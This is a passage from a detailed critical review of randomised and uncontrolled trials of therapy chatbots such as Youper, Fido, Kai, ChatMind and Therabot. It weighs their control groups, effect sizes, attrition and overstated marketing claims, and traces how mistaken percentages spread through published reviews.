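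Another cited trial, *Guided Self-Help Works* (Moberg, Niles and Beermann, 2019), did have a waiting list. It tested Pacifica, a self-help app with CBT and mindfulness exercises, in 500 adults. Over a month, anxiety fell by 0.66 standard deviations with the app and by 0.23 on the waiting list, so about a third of the improvement would probably have happened anyway. If the same were true of Youper, its own effect on anxiety would be about 0.37 standard deviations, or 1.9 points, which would be a useful result for a cheap app.

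A larger share of Youper's improvement may well have happened anyway. The Pacifica trial excluded anyone who scored above 14 on either its anxiety or its depression questionnaire, whereas the average Youper subscriber started above 14 on depression. Higher starting scores leave more room for regression to the mean. Youper also gave its questionnaires only to users who reported a past diagnosis or had raised scores on a short screening test. These users completed their first questionnaire within three days of subscribing, when many were probably feeling particularly bad.

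The timing of the improvement is consistent with regression to the mean. If people start at an unusually bad moment, their symptom scores should drop by the second measurement and then change little. But effective treatments also often bring early gains followed by a plateau, so the timing doesn't show whether Youper caused the improvement.

The pandemic may also have affected subscribers' symptoms, although the paper doesn't discuss this. Some people who subscribed in late March 2020 were presumably reacting to the first lockdowns, and may have become calmer as they got used to them. Others may have lost their jobs and got worse.

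Symptoms in the control groups of other chatbot trials changed by very different amounts. Average PHQ-9 scores barely changed among the untreated Canadians in the Wysa trial, but fell by 2.6 points among the London patients who had NHS therapy without Wysa. People given a self-help book in the Fido trial also improved. The 2.8-point fall among Youper subscribers could therefore reflect a worthwhile effect of the app or almost none.

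### Medication and therapy

At least 48% of the subscribers were taking prescribed medication or having psychotherapy. Mehta and colleagues consider these treatments unlikely to explain the results, because people who had them improved about as much as people who didn't. But the same pattern would appear if neither Youper nor the other treatments had any effect and everyone was recovering on their own.

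The paper doesn't report when the other treatment began, which also matters. Someone who started therapy in the same week as the app might improve a good deal, while someone who has taken the same antidepressant for three years has no particular reason to improve in a given fortnight. A yes-or-no question about current treatment puts both in the same group.

In the Pacifica trial, anxiety among people on psychiatric medication fell about as much on the waiting list as with the app. Without the waiting list, Moberg and colleagues might have credited the app with improvements that would have happened anyway. This doesn't establish that such apps are useless to people on medication, because the researchers tested 11 characteristics against four outcomes and only 2 of the 44 results were significant, about as many as one would expect by chance.

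### The cumulative regulation hypothesis

Mehta and colleagues also tested a theory of how Youper might work, which they call the cumulative regulation hypothesis. They propose that each time a user calms a negative emotion, this adds a little to lasting relief from anxiety and depression. The idea is plausible, since someone who learns to interrupt their worrying may come to worry less often.

To test it, they calculated each user's success rate in conversations that began with a negative emotion. They then checked whether this rate predicted later symptoms after adjusting for earlier ones. In the first two weeks, a success rate 10 percentage points higher went with a score 0.2 points lower on each questionnaire. In the next two weeks, the link was weaker for depression (0.13 points) and not significant for anxiety.

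The association is fairly small, although the authors describe it as strong. Of two users who started with the same symptoms, one who succeeded 90% of the time would score only 0.6 points lower at week 2 than one who succeeded 60% of the time.

The proportion of successes is also a strange way to measure whether successes accumulate. Someone who felt better after their only conversation scores 100%, while someone who felt better after 15 of 20 conversations scores 75%, even though the second user should benefit more if successes add up. A fairer test would have used the number of successes, although, as in the first Wysa study, people who use an app more may differ in other ways.

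Even a strong association would not show that calming emotions in the app reduced symptoms. If a user's exams end a week after she subscribes, she will probably find it easier to calm down during conversations and her anxiety score will fall, both because the exams are over. People who tend to answer questions cheerfully would also produce a correlation. Adjusting for the first questionnaire helps with differences at the start, but not with later changes.

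The week 2 score covers the same fortnight as the conversations that supposedly caused it, so it isn't clear which came first. Feeling less anxious may have made the conversations go better.

Mehta and colleagues agree that testing the mechanism properly requires randomisation. They may already have had some, because they describe the app as choosing its exercises at random. They could have checked whether users calmed down more after examining a negative thought than after, for example, listening to white noise, but the paper reports no such comparison. That comparison would have been much better evidence about which parts of Youper help, although it wouldn't have shown whether the app is better than nothing.

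### How 24% became 43%

Anxiety fell by 24% and depression by 19% over two weeks. Youper (2021) reported these figures correctly in a press release, but claimed that scientists at Stanford had "confirmed" that the treatment was effective. Two of the study's six authors were at Stanford, and the other four were Youper employees who held shares in the company. The release also said that the reduction lasted for four weeks, which is true of anxiety and roughly true of depression, for which the reduction had shrunk to 17%.

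Later descriptions make stronger claims for the app. In a previous version of its App Store listing, Youper put the study under the heading "proven effective by scientists". In England, Shropshire Council's online directory entry, *Youper artificial intelligence for mental health*, describes the app as "proven clinically effective" by Stanford researchers and is tagged as children's mental health. The study reported no separate results for children, and without a control group it couldn't have proved effectiveness for adults either.

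The abstract of *Artificial Intelligence-Powered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Chatbots, a Systematic Review* (Farzan, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2025) reports that Youper produced much larger decreases, of 48% in depression and 43% in anxiety. A 48% decrease would have taken the average depression score from 14.4 to 7.5, which is in the mild range, but the actual average at week 2 was 11.6.

The 48% and 43% in the review's abstract don't appear in its results section, which gives the correct effect sizes of 0.46 and 0.57. The Youper paper does contain percentages that round to 48% and 43%, but they measure other things. It reports that 47.84% of subscribers were on medication or in therapy, and that 42.66% were still using the app in week 4. Someone probably copied the wrong numbers into the abstract. There is no proof of this, but it would be quite a coincidence for both to match.

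The error has since spread. Bobkov, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Telepsychiatry and Artificial Intelligence*, report that chatbots "such as Woebot and Youper" can reduce anxiety by up to 43% and depression by up to 48%. They appear to have taken these figures from Farzan and colleagues, and the figures seem to describe how many people in one study had other treatment and how many kept using an app. Bobkov, Cheng and colleagues do warn that many of the underlying studies had no control group, but a reader would still think the figures summarise several trials, some of them randomised.

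### Youper since the study

Mehta and colleagues concluded that Youper should be tested in a randomised trial. Farzan and colleagues, who searched for studies published up to June 2024, found only the 2021 paper on Youper. The company's current App Store listing doesn't mention a trial either, though it would be an obvious place to advertise a good result.

The company expanded its service before it had that evidence. In the 2021 press release, Youper announced video appointments with medical providers, monthly medication deliveries, and support from "care counselors", starting in California. Founder Jose Hamilton Vargas said the study had led the company to expand, but the study had tested only the automated exercises, so it provided no evidence about the new service.

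The current listing mentions none of these services. Youper now advertises an AI that guides people through conversations and exercises, with subscriptions and other purchases priced from $9.99 to $89.99. The company claims more than 3 million users and says over 80% report that the app has helped them manage their mental health. It also says the app offers no diagnostic measurements or treatment advice, and a reviewer for the American Psychiatric Association noted that the app does not explicitly claim to be medical. The 2021 paper, by contrast, called Youper a treatment for anxiety and depression.

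The listing doesn't explain how the app now produces its replies. If a language model has replaced the decision tree, the 2021 results are weak evidence about the product on sale today.

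## Fido: a Polish chatbot compared with a self-help book

Karkosz and colleagues compared Fido with a CBT workbook, a stronger comparison than the ebook in the 2017 Woebot trial or the untreated group in the Canadian Wysa trial. Depression and anxiety fell by similar amounts in both groups. This is fairly good evidence that Fido is not much better than the workbook. It doesn't show that either works, because every participant received one or the other.

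### Who took part and what they received

In May and June 2022 the researchers advertised on Facebook and Instagram, screened 245 people and accepted 81. Participants were aged 18 to 35 and could travel to the laboratory in Poznań. None was having psychotherapy or coaching or taking psychiatric medication, so other treatment is less likely to explain their improvement than that of Youper's subscribers. About 70% were women and about half were students.

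People could join if they had at least mild symptoms on either a 20-item depression questionnaire (the CESD-R) or a questionnaire about worry, so someone who worried a lot could take part without being depressed. Some participants probably had a depressive disorder, although Karkosz and colleagues call the sample "subclinical". They didn't interview anyone to check for a diagnosis, and the workbook group's average PHQ-9 score of nearly 12 is in the moderate range.

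A computer script assigned 40 people to Fido and 41 to the Polish edition of *Mind Over Mood*. Fido began by asking users their gender, presumably because Polish verbs and adjectives change with it, and then taught them about common distortions in thinking. They could then choose from a menu that included the ABC technique, gratitude exercises and information about depression and anxiety. The book group received seven chapters. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Chatbot Intervention for Anxiety and Depressive Symptoms in Young Adults*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, lists worksheets among these materials.

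Both groups could use their materials as much or as little as they liked for two weeks. Both received the five emailed surveys, and everyone could earn 160 złoty (about $40) for completing the study. The groups had similar CBT lessons and the same reminders, but only one had a chatbot, which is close to the comparison that the 2017 Woebot trial lacked.

### Results after two weeks and a month later

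| Questionnaire | Fido, start | Fido, week 2 | Fido, follow-up | Book, start | Book, week 2 | Book, follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHQ-9 (depression) | 9.97 | 7.64 | 7.22 | 11.87 | 9.11 | 9.50 |
| CESD-R (depression) | 28.33 | 20.33 | 18.41 | 30.74 | 23.03 | 23.00 |
| STAI (anxiety) | 51.86 | 48.82 | 47.44 | 52.42 | 48.54 | 49.53 |
| Life satisfaction | 17.61 | 18.97 | 20.00 | 19.50 | 20.91 | 19.91 |
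| Loneliness | 45.44 | 43.06 | 41.67 | 42.39 | 41.49 | 43.69 |

Scores improved over time on everything except loneliness, but the groups did not differ significantly on any primary outcome, either after two weeks or at the follow-up a month later. The researchers had predicted that Fido would do better. They listed all their symptom and well-being questionnaires as primary outcomes, which would have been a concern if Fido had done significantly better on one of them.

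The timing of the registration matters less than usual for the same reason. Karkosz and colleagues call their Open Science Framework registration prospective in the preprint's abstract, but in the published paper they date it to the enrolment period.

The analyses left out people who stopped answering. The degrees of freedom imply that the researchers analysed 68 people at two weeks and 59 at follow-up. Because questionnaire totals are whole numbers, the group sizes can be worked out from the published averages, which fit 33 Fido users and 35 readers at two weeks, and 27 and 32 at follow-up. By then, a third of the people assigned to Fido and just over a fifth of those assigned to the book had stopped answering. The claim that the improvement lasted a month is therefore based only on those who answered at follow-up, and some of the others may have relapsed.

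The published table also mistakenly repeats the PHQ-9 averages in the row for worry, for both groups at all three times. These figures can't be right, because the worry questionnaire has 16 items scored from 1 to 5, so the lowest possible score is 16. The combined change for the two groups, a fall of 2.36 points, matches the statistical test in the text, so the mistake is probably confined to the group averages. At screening, before the trial began, the average worry scores were 59.8 for Fido and 59.3 for the book. The data are on the Open Science Framework, so readers can calculate the missing averages.

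### Why Woebot's advantage did not reappear

Karkosz and colleagues say plainly that they did not replicate the Woebot result. But they overstate that result by describing it as an advantage on both anxiety and depression, when only the difference on depression was significant.

PHQ-9 scores fell by similar amounts in the two chatbot groups, 2.3 points with Fido and about 3.2 with Woebot. Most of the difference between the trials' results comes from the comparison groups. Scores fell by 2.8 points among the workbook readers in the Fido trial but did not improve among the ebook readers in the Woebot trial.

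The researchers attribute this to the workbook's exercises, and add that their regular surveys may have kept people reading. If they are right, which is plausible, Woebot's advantage in 2017 may have come more from the CBT exercises or the reminders than from the conversation. But the 2017 ebook group may have done unusually badly, in which case a better book explains only part of the gap. A trial comparing a chatbot, a workbook and an information booklet could have distinguished these explanations.

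Karkosz and colleagues also consider whether Fido is a worse chatbot than Woebot, but argue that the strength of the workbook better explains their result. Users of the two chatbots improved by similar amounts, which gives this argument some support, but the comparison is a poor basis for ranking the products because the participants lived in different countries and had different starting scores.

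### No detected difference is not equivalence

As in the NHS trial of Wysa, the width of the confidence interval shows how large an effect a non-significant result can rule out. The paper gives an interval only for the two groups together, but this is enough to estimate the interval for the difference between them.

Readers of the self-help book improved by 0.4 points more than Fido users on the PHQ-9. Scores fell by an average of 2.56 points across both groups, with a 95% confidence interval extending about 0.9 points either side. The standard error of the difference between two groups' changes is twice that of their average, so the interval for the difference extends about 1.75 points either side, from 1.3 points in Fido's favour to 2.2 in the book's. The Fido group also started nearly 2 points lower, which left it less room to improve. Adjusting for this would bring the estimated difference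 close to zero.

This result is quite informative for a trial of 81 people. Fido is very unlikely to beat this workbook by the 2.5 points that separated Woebot from the ebook, though a smaller advantage is harder to rule out. *Are Therapy Chatbots Effective for Depression and Anxiety?*, from the American Psychoanalytic Association (APsA), describes a meta-analysis of 18 trials of CBT chatbots, which found effects on depression of 0.25 to 0.33 standard deviations. An effect of that size would be about 1.5 points in the Fido sample, and the trial had less than a 50% chance of detecting it.

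Claiming equivalence requires more than finding no significant difference. Like the non-inferiority claim for Woebot in adolescents, it requires a margin chosen beforehand, but the confidence interval must fall within that margin in both directions. Palmer and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Artificial Intelligence and Human Support in Mental Health*, set a non-inferiority margin in advance for a programme they compared with human-delivered care. Karkosz and colleagues planned to show that Fido was better than the self-help book, so they had no reason to set a margin.

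The Fido result would have been borderline with a margin of 2 points and would clearly have failed with a margin of 1 point. Choosing between these margins after seeing the results would defeat the purpose of setting one.

A 2-point margin would be a bad choice in any case. Participants improved by only about 2.5 points in total, and some of that would probably have happened without help. If the workbook lowered scores by 1.5 points and Fido did nothing, the two would still count as equivalent under a 2-point margin. The margin needs to be well below the benefit of the comparison treatment, and this trial can't show how large that benefit was.

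### Whether Fido "was effective"

The paper states that Fido "was effective" in reducing depression, anxiety and worry. The evidence is the change within the Fido group, and the workbook readers can't serve as an untreated group. The readers had no chatbot, yet their PHQ-9 scores fell almost exactly as much in two weeks as those of Youper's subscribers.

Karkosz and colleagues acknowledge that everyone may have improved because of time or regression to the mean, but reply that depression and worry did not change between screening and the start of the trial, and improved only once people had Fido or the workbook. On the CESD-R, the Fido group averaged 27.6 at screening and 28.3 at the start, and the workbook group averaged 31.0 and 30.7. Both averages then fell by about 8 points.

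This is a better argument than Youper's researchers had. Participants qualified by scoring high at screening, so regression to the mean should have begun to lower their scores by the next measurement, but apparently it didn't. The strength of the argument depends on the time between the two measurements. If it was only a few days, most people would still have been in the same bad patch, and the questionnaires would have covered some of the same days.

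Other things may have changed at about the time the trial began. Recruitment took place in May and June, so many of the students would have been finishing their summer exams during the trial. Participants had also just visited a laboratory, been told they would get help and started receiving regular messages from researchers. Anxiety fell by 3 to 4 points in each group on a scale that asks how people generally feel, which the paper describes as measuring a relatively fixed trait. Two weeks of self-help might change such a trait, but people may also have answered a little more positively the second time.

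There is also an indirect case for Fido, which did about as well as the workbook. If the workbook works, Fido presumably does too. The researchers cite earlier evidence for *Mind Over Mood*, but it comes from a study of CBT using the book, while these participants read seven chapters on their own. Grodniewicz and Hohol warn against this kind of inference, here applied to a book. Still, self-guided CBT has enough support elsewhere that the workbook probably did some good.

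### The same result in less time

Readers reported spending an average of 118 minutes on the book, and Fido users 79 minutes on the chatbot. Karkosz and colleagues conclude that Fido achieved comparable effects "in a shorter period of time", which they call an obvious benefit for people who struggle to concentrate.

The difference in reported time is probably real (P = 0.008), but the totals are not precise. Each of the five surveys asked about the previous 48 hours, so together they covered at most 10 of the 14 days. Participants answered from memory in 10-minute steps. The two groups reported using their materials a similar number of times.

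The argument also holds only if time spent with the chatbot or the workbook caused the improvement. If scores fell because exams ended or through regression to the mean, that time is irrelevant. Judged by improvement per minute, a waiting list on which people improved by 2.5 points would be the most efficient treatment, since it takes no time. If the workbook does work, its readers might have gained just as much from the first 79 minutes, which could be tested by assigning people to different amounts of reading.

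Even if Fido works as well as the book, it saved users only about 38 minutes over the days surveyed, or around 4 minutes a day. Some people who find a chapter daunting might welcome that. There is no evidence that Fido helped people improve sooner, because the researchers measured both groups' symptoms at the same two-week point.

SWPS University went further when it announced the company set up to sell Fido. It claimed that Fido lowers depression and anxiety at least as effectively as daily exercises from a recognised self-help book, and twice as fast. In the trial, the book group took about one and a half times as long as the Fido group. The trial did not require daily exercises, and it did not test for non-inferiority, which is what "at least as effectively" means. The university's English article on the study is more accurate because it reports that the two groups' results did not differ,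 though it also says that Fido users achieved them faster.

### Misunderstandings and a weak bond

The researchers predicted that users would rate their working alliance with Fido at 4 or more out of 5, but the average was 2.71. They point out that two of the questionnaire's three parts cover agreement on goals and tasks, which Fido does not set. The third part, on the user's bond with the chatbot, is a fairer measure for this kind of program, but its average of 3.25 was still well below the prediction.

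Younger users rated their bond with Fido at 3.59 and older users at 2.79. Karkosz and colleagues compare the younger half's score with the 3.8 reported for Woebot. This comparison slightly favours Fido, because the Woebot figure is an average for all its users. The researchers split the group by age only after noticing a correlation in the data, and with 33 people, the size of the difference between the age groups is very uncertain.

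Misunderstandings probably account for part of the low rating. Sixteen volunteers gave feedback on Fido, and their most common complaint was that it often failed to recognise what they meant and told them so. Users who felt better understood also reported a much stronger alliance (r = 0.79). Classifying messages is harder in Polish than in English because Polish nouns, adjectives and verbs take many different endings, so a developer needs examples of more word forms to cover the same range of thoughts. Telling users that it had not understood them was at least safer than replying confidently to something they did not say.

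The most prominent benefit volunteers mentioned was that Fido had encouraged them to start conventional therapy. This could be valuable in a country where people put off seeking help, and a symptom questionnaire would not measure it. It also makes the follow-up results harder to interpret, since anyone who had started therapy by then might have stayed better because of the therapist.

### Loneliness among frequent users

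Loneliness did not fall significantly in the trial as a whole, and the groups did not differ. In a further analysis, people who reported using Fido more often were less lonely after two weeks (r = −0.48). The researchers then split the Fido group at the median frequency of use, and only the frequent users, about 17 people, had become less lonely.

Karkosz and colleagues label this analysis exploratory, but they still cite it in the abstract's conclusions as evidence that Fido works. It has the same weakness as the comparison of heavy and light Wysa users, since people who are already feeling better may use an app more. Splitting the workbook readers in the same way would be a useful check. If frequent readers had also become less lonely, the improvement among frequent Fido users would more likely be due to the kind of person who keeps going than to the chatbot's company.

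When the researchers compared the same people's loneliness at the start and at follow-up, they found no significant difference. The average fell by nearly 4 points in the Fido group and rose by 1 in the workbook group, but nine of the 36 Fido users in the starting average were missing by follow-up. If those nine were lonelier than the rest, the average would fall even if no one became less lonely.

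A chatbot could plausibly relieve loneliness for a while, and the paper's suggestion to repeat the test with chatbots that offer no therapy is sensible. Until someone does that, the possibility is only a reason to run another study.

### Fido since the trial

The Fido team has since run a five-week study with three groups. According to SWPS University, one group had therapy with a psychotherapist, another had therapy plus the chatbot, and the third had no intervention. The university said the results would appear soon, but they do not seem to have been published yet.

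That study finally includes an untreated group, but no group used Fido alone, so it can't settle whether the chatbot works by itself, the question the 2022 trial left open. Comparing the two therapy groups could show whether Fido adds anything to a therapist's work. Comparing therapy plus Fido with no treatment would mostly show whether therapy helps.

The team may no longer need the answer, because SWPS University's spin-off company is developing a companion system, Fido Therapy Manager, which lets CBT therapists follow their clients' progress between sessions. The company has been piloting the system with therapists, and the university also planned a study at a community mental health centre in Poznań. The new product involves a therapist, and in Fido 2.0 a language model helps run the conversation. These are the two differences from the trial version that matter most here, so the 2022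 results can't be carried over to the new product.

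## Newer automated chatbots compared with therapy groups, general chatbots and waiting lists

Kai, ChatMind and Therabot are generative chatbots, so their trials don't establish that the scripted versions of Woebot, Wysa, Youper or Fido worked. The trials do help show whether an automated chatbot can relieve depression and anxiety. The Kai trial is several times larger than any randomised trial of the four older products, and the ChatMind trial compares a therapy chatbot with a general one.

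### Kai, group therapy and a waiting list

Kai works inside WhatsApp or iMessage. It combines open conversation with set exercises from CBT and related therapies, and sends prompts in the morning and evening. Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues tested Kai on 995 university students in Israel who reported psychological distress (*Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 336 students to Kai for 12 weeks, 331 to face-to-face group therapy and 328 to a waiting list.

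The same team gives fuller figures for 977 of these students in *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators of conversational AI–based mental health* (2026). The table shows how far ahead the Kai group was on each questionnaire, in points.

| Outcome | Ahead of group therapy, week 12 | Ahead of waiting list, week 12 | Ahead of group therapy, 3 months later | Ahead of waiting list, 3 months later |
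|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAD-7 (anxiety) | 2.10 | 2.08 | 1.58 | 2.01 |
| PHQ-9 (depression) | 0.65 (not significant) | 1.91 | 0.86 (not significant) | 1.79 |
| Post-traumatic stress | no significant difference | no significant difference | no significant difference | no significant difference |
| Well-being (0 to 100) | 5.63 | 8.92 | 6.31 | 10.46 |
| Life satisfaction | 1.01 | 2.50 | 2.05 | 2.64 |

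The main paper's figures for all 995 students are nearly the same. The Kai group's advantage over the waiting-list group on depression is close to the 2 points that the NHS researchers treated as meaningful, and the sample is large enough that the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

However, the Kai group improved by only 0.9 points on both the GAD-7 and the PHQ-9. Most of its lead on anxiety came from the other students getting worse. Average GAD-7 scores rose from 7.50 to 8.66 on the waiting list and from 7.47 to 8.65 in group therapy. Reichman University's *Therapy at your fingertips* describes prolonged security tensions in Israel at the time, which could explain a general rise in anxiety. If so, Kai may have protected students from getting worse more than it relieved the anxiety they already had. That benefit would be worthwhile but might not appear in calmer times.

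The waiting list's anxiety scores are also strangely stable. Of its 110 students who started with a GAD-7 score of 10 or more, only 8 were below 10 at week 12, compared with 52 of 92 in the Kai group. Regression to the mean would normally bring more than 8 people below 10, even with average anxiety rising by a point. By contrast, 25 of the waiting list's 46 high scorers on the post-traumatic stress questionnaire dropped below its cutoff. There may be a good explanation, but most readers can't look for it because the researchers share the data only on request.

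### How good was the group therapy?

The group therapy did not measurably reduce anxiety in this trial, so outperforming it on that outcome is equivalent to outperforming a waiting list.

It isn't obvious why the therapy failed. Students attended an average of 10.3 of the 12 weekly sessions, each lasting 90 minutes and led by a licensed clinical psychologist. The sessions taught CBT skills, relaxation and mindfulness, and 91% of students rated them helpful. (Over 90% of Kai's users also said they had learned new coping strategies, and the group therapy result shows how little such ratings reveal about symptoms.)

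One likely reason is that each group had about 20 people, which leaves little time for anyone's particular worries. The therapy reduced depression by 1.25 points more than the waiting list at week 12, though the difference was not significant at the later follow-up. Shoshani and colleagues acknowledge that students could use Kai whenever they liked and that it tailored its content to them, whereas the groups met once a week and followed a shared plan. The trial therefore can't separate the effect of talking to a chatbot from the effects of convenience and individual attention. The 324 people in therapy were also split into about 16 groups, and they provide less information than 324 unconnected people would because members of a group share a psychologist and influence each other. The published analysis does not appear to allow for this, so its confidence intervals for the comparison with therapy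 are probably too narrow.

More intensive therapy outperformed a different chatbot. *The Digital Mirror* (Cavalera, Frisone and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of 104 women with anxiety disorders living in conflict zones. Some had daily support from a chatbot called Friend, and the others had three hour-long sessions a week with a psychologist. Anxiety fell in both groups, but more in the group seeing psychologists. Three hours a week is far more than most health services could offer, so the two trials don't really conflict. They suggest that a chatbot can outperform a weekly class of 20 and still be less effective than frequent therapy. Neither trial tests Kai against ordinary individual counselling. The ISRCTN registry entry, *Testing an AI emotional support companion for university students' psychological wellbeing* (2025), describes a second experiment that would make this comparison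 at the university's counselling service, but lists no results from it.

### Who benefited, and how much they used Kai

On anxiety, Kai's advantage over the waiting list was about 2.9 points among lonelier students and 1.1 points among less lonely ones. This is better evidence than the link between Fido use and loneliness, because the researchers measured loneliness at the start and compared randomly assigned groups.

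The lonelier students also wrote about twice as much to Kai, and students who sent more messages improved more. Shoshani and colleagues conclude that greater use may explain why lonely students gained more, though they call this analysis exploratory. A common weakness of such analyses is that people who are already improving may write more.

Students spent an estimated average of 82 minutes a week with Kai, about as long as one group session. This figure is exactly the average weekly word count divided by 20, and the same ratio holds for the lonelier and less lonely students. The researchers therefore seem to have calculated the time from word counts, and the actual time is unknown.

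Dolan (2026) reports in *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression* that students who used Kai also became less likely to say they would seek traditional therapy. This is fine if they no longer needed therapy, but worrying if a gain of about a point persuaded someone with serious depression to stop looking for help. Another chatbot may have had the opposite effect. In a 60-person trial that Cavalera and colleagues describe, 93% of chatbot users entered treatment within three months, compared with 70% of the control group.

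### Attrition, registration and the clinicians behind Kai

By the follow-up three months after treatment ended, 36% of the 977 students had stopped answering, in almost equal proportions across the groups. The week 12 results look far more complete, with scores for all 977. That would be very unusual for students in a three-month study, though they did receive academic credit for taking part. The main paper counts 18 more students as randomised, and perhaps they supplied no scores at week 12. If so, dropout by week 12 was under 2%, too little to affect the result much.

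Shoshani and colleagues call the trial preregistered, but they registered it on 12 May 2025, after they began collecting data in April. Every student would have had to start by about 4 May to reach the final follow-up by the reported end date of 27 October. The registry gives different enrolment dates, so one set must be wrong. Either way, the researchers registered their outcomes before anyone could have finished the 12 weeks, which is the more important safeguard. Those outcomes included substance use, which neither paper lists as an outcome.

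The registry describes the trial as "self-funded without external financial support". Shoshani, who led it, is also chief psychologist at Kai.ai, which makes Kai.

No clinician conducted the conversations, but software screened students' messages for signs of acute distress, and licensed clinicians reviewed the flagged conversations in real time and could contact the student. Reichman University adds that a human support team was available around the clock. The companion paper doesn't report how often anyone stepped in. According to ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026), there were no serious adverse events, and 4 Kai users and 5 members of the therapy groups had brief increases in distress.

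These clinicians probably had little effect on the average anxiety score, since most students may never have heard from them, but they matter much more for safety. Shoshani, the trial's lead researcher, told Dolan that such a system should be "constantly monitored by clinical professionals".

### A therapy chatbot against ChatGPT

When the control group uses an ordinary chatbot, both groups get conversation, attention and a new piece of technology. Any difference in their outcomes should then mostly reflect the therapeutic content of the other chatbot.

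In the trial reported in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) assigned 44 adults to ChatMind, 60 to ChatGPT and 43 to no chatbot for three weeks. ChatMind uses a language model to deliver solution-focused therapy, in which the user describes a problem and the outcome they hope for, then works out a small step towards that outcome. The researchers asked both chatbot groups to have three conversations a week.

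PHQ-9 scores improved by 2.7 points more with ChatMind and 2.5 points more with ChatGPT than with no chatbot. The 0.2-point difference between the two chatbots was not significant, nor was ChatMind's 0.6-point advantage over ChatGPT on anxiety. The groups also did not differ significantly on well-being or on a second depression scale.

ChatMind's therapeutic design may have added little, but the trial was too small to confirm this. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in depression scores runs from 2.6 points in ChatMind's favour to 2.2 in ChatGPT's. Kuta and colleagues planned the trial as a pilot and calculated the minimum sample size needed to detect an effect of d = 1.24, which hardly any treatment achieves even against no treatment. A trial comparing two therapy chatbots would need hundreds of users per chatbot to detect a one-point difference.

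ChatGPT's replies can also include therapeutic content. The researchers told people to talk to it about whatever was bothering them, as if it were a therapy chatbot. Someone who wrote that a friend must hate them for not replying could well have been asked for other explanations, as in the ABC exercise. The comparison therefore tests whether a specialised product is better than a general one that can give similar advice, but it can't show whether therapeutic content matters at all.

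In the ChatMind group, 39% completed all nine sessions, compared with 62% of the ChatGPT group. ChatMind users had to enter a promotional code and follow a fixed session format, which may have put some off. But the app recorded ChatMind sessions automatically, while ChatGPT users only had to confirm each week that they had done theirs, and some may have reported sessions they hadn't completed.

About 37% of participants did not complete the final questionnaire. A table in the paper lists many more dropouts, including 66% of the ChatMind group. The table may also count people who skipped sessions, but that doesn't explain why it disagrees with the text about the group that had no sessions.

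Both chatbots' advantage over no chatbot should also be treated with some caution, because it appeared on only one of two depression scales and participants knew which group they were in. Neither chatbot's benefit reached 3.3 points on the PHQ-9, which Kuta and colleagues take as the smallest difference that matters to patients, though both met the 2-point standard of the NHS trial of Wysa. ChatMind ran without clinicians reviewing the conversations, automatically detecting messages about suicide or self-harm and directing users to helplines. This makes the trial more relevant to unattended use than the Kai trial, but 147 people not being treated for any psychiatric condition are too few to reveal rare harms.

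ELIZA, which mostly rephrases what users type, is a cleaner comparison because it contains so little therapy. Two trials compared it with MYLO, a scripted chatbot that helps students work through a problem. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined them in *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion* and found that MYLO users did slightly worse on both depression and anxiety. The difference could easily be due to chance, and the data are also consistent with an advantage of more than half a standard deviation for MYLO. With the small trial of Woebot against ELIZA, that makes three comparisons in which a scripted therapy chatbot did not show an advantage over a program with almost no therapy in it. None was large enough to settle the matter, but they should lower confidence that the CBT content caused the older chatbots' better results.

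### Therabot and the clinicians who watched it

Therabot is a generative chatbot from Dartmouth College in the United States. Michael Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth compared it with a waiting list in a trial of 210 people with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders. Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) reports that symptoms of all three conditions improved more with Therabot than on the waiting list. According to Cavalera and colleagues, the treatment lasted a month and the benefits were still present after two months.

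Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbot effectively treats depression, anxiety, eating disorders* reports reductions of 51% in depression symptoms, 31% in anxiety and 19% in eating disorder symptoms. These are within-group changes, not differences from the waiting-list group.

In Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), Nicholas Jacobson, one of the researchers, compared Therabot's results with those of "gold-standard cognitive therapy with outpatient providers". Participants used Therabot for six hours on average, which Jacobson equates to about eight therapy sessions. But nobody in the trial was assigned to a therapist. People who enter a chatbot trial may differ from a therapist's patients in how ill they are and how likely they are to recover anyway, so this comparison is weak evidence that the treatments are equally good. The Kai and Friend trials had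 problems, but they did assign people to either a chatbot or a therapist.

Clinicians in the study monitored Therabot's responses, as Fierce Healthcare also reports, so the trial tested the chatbot with human oversight. Much of the symptom improvement might well have occurred without that oversight, because Therabot held the conversations itself. But the trial can't show that the program is safe on its own. If it gives one dangerous reply in several thousand, a clinician who notices can correct it the same day, and the participant's symptom scores may never reflect it. Without monitoring, no clinician would be there to correct the bad advice.

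### What the pooled results add

Meta-analyses include more participants than any single trial, but their estimates of how much chatbots help differ. Besides the reviews by Gong, Yuan and Shao and their colleagues, *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions* summarises an earlier meta-analysis of 18 trials with 3,477 participants. The figures below are between-group differences in standard deviations, and positive numbers favour the chatbot.

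| Review | What it compared | Depression | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong and colleagues | CBT chatbots with any control, 29 trials | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| Yuan and colleagues | CBT chatbots with usual care, books or waiting lists, 10 trials | 0.40 | 0.03 |
| Shao and colleagues | Chatbots for students with waiting lists or other weak controls, 3 or 4 trials | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Shao and colleagues | MYLO with ELIZA, 2 trials | −0.17 | −0.19 |
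| 18-trial review in *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions* | Chatbots with any control | 0.26 | 0.19 |

The highest figure for depression may be partly due to how it was calculated. Gong and colleagues calculated effects from each group's change in score. Where a trial didn't report how widely those changes varied, they assumed a correlation (r) of 0.85 between people's first and second depression scores. The standard deviation of the changes is then about 0.55 times that of the scores themselves (√(2(1 − r))).

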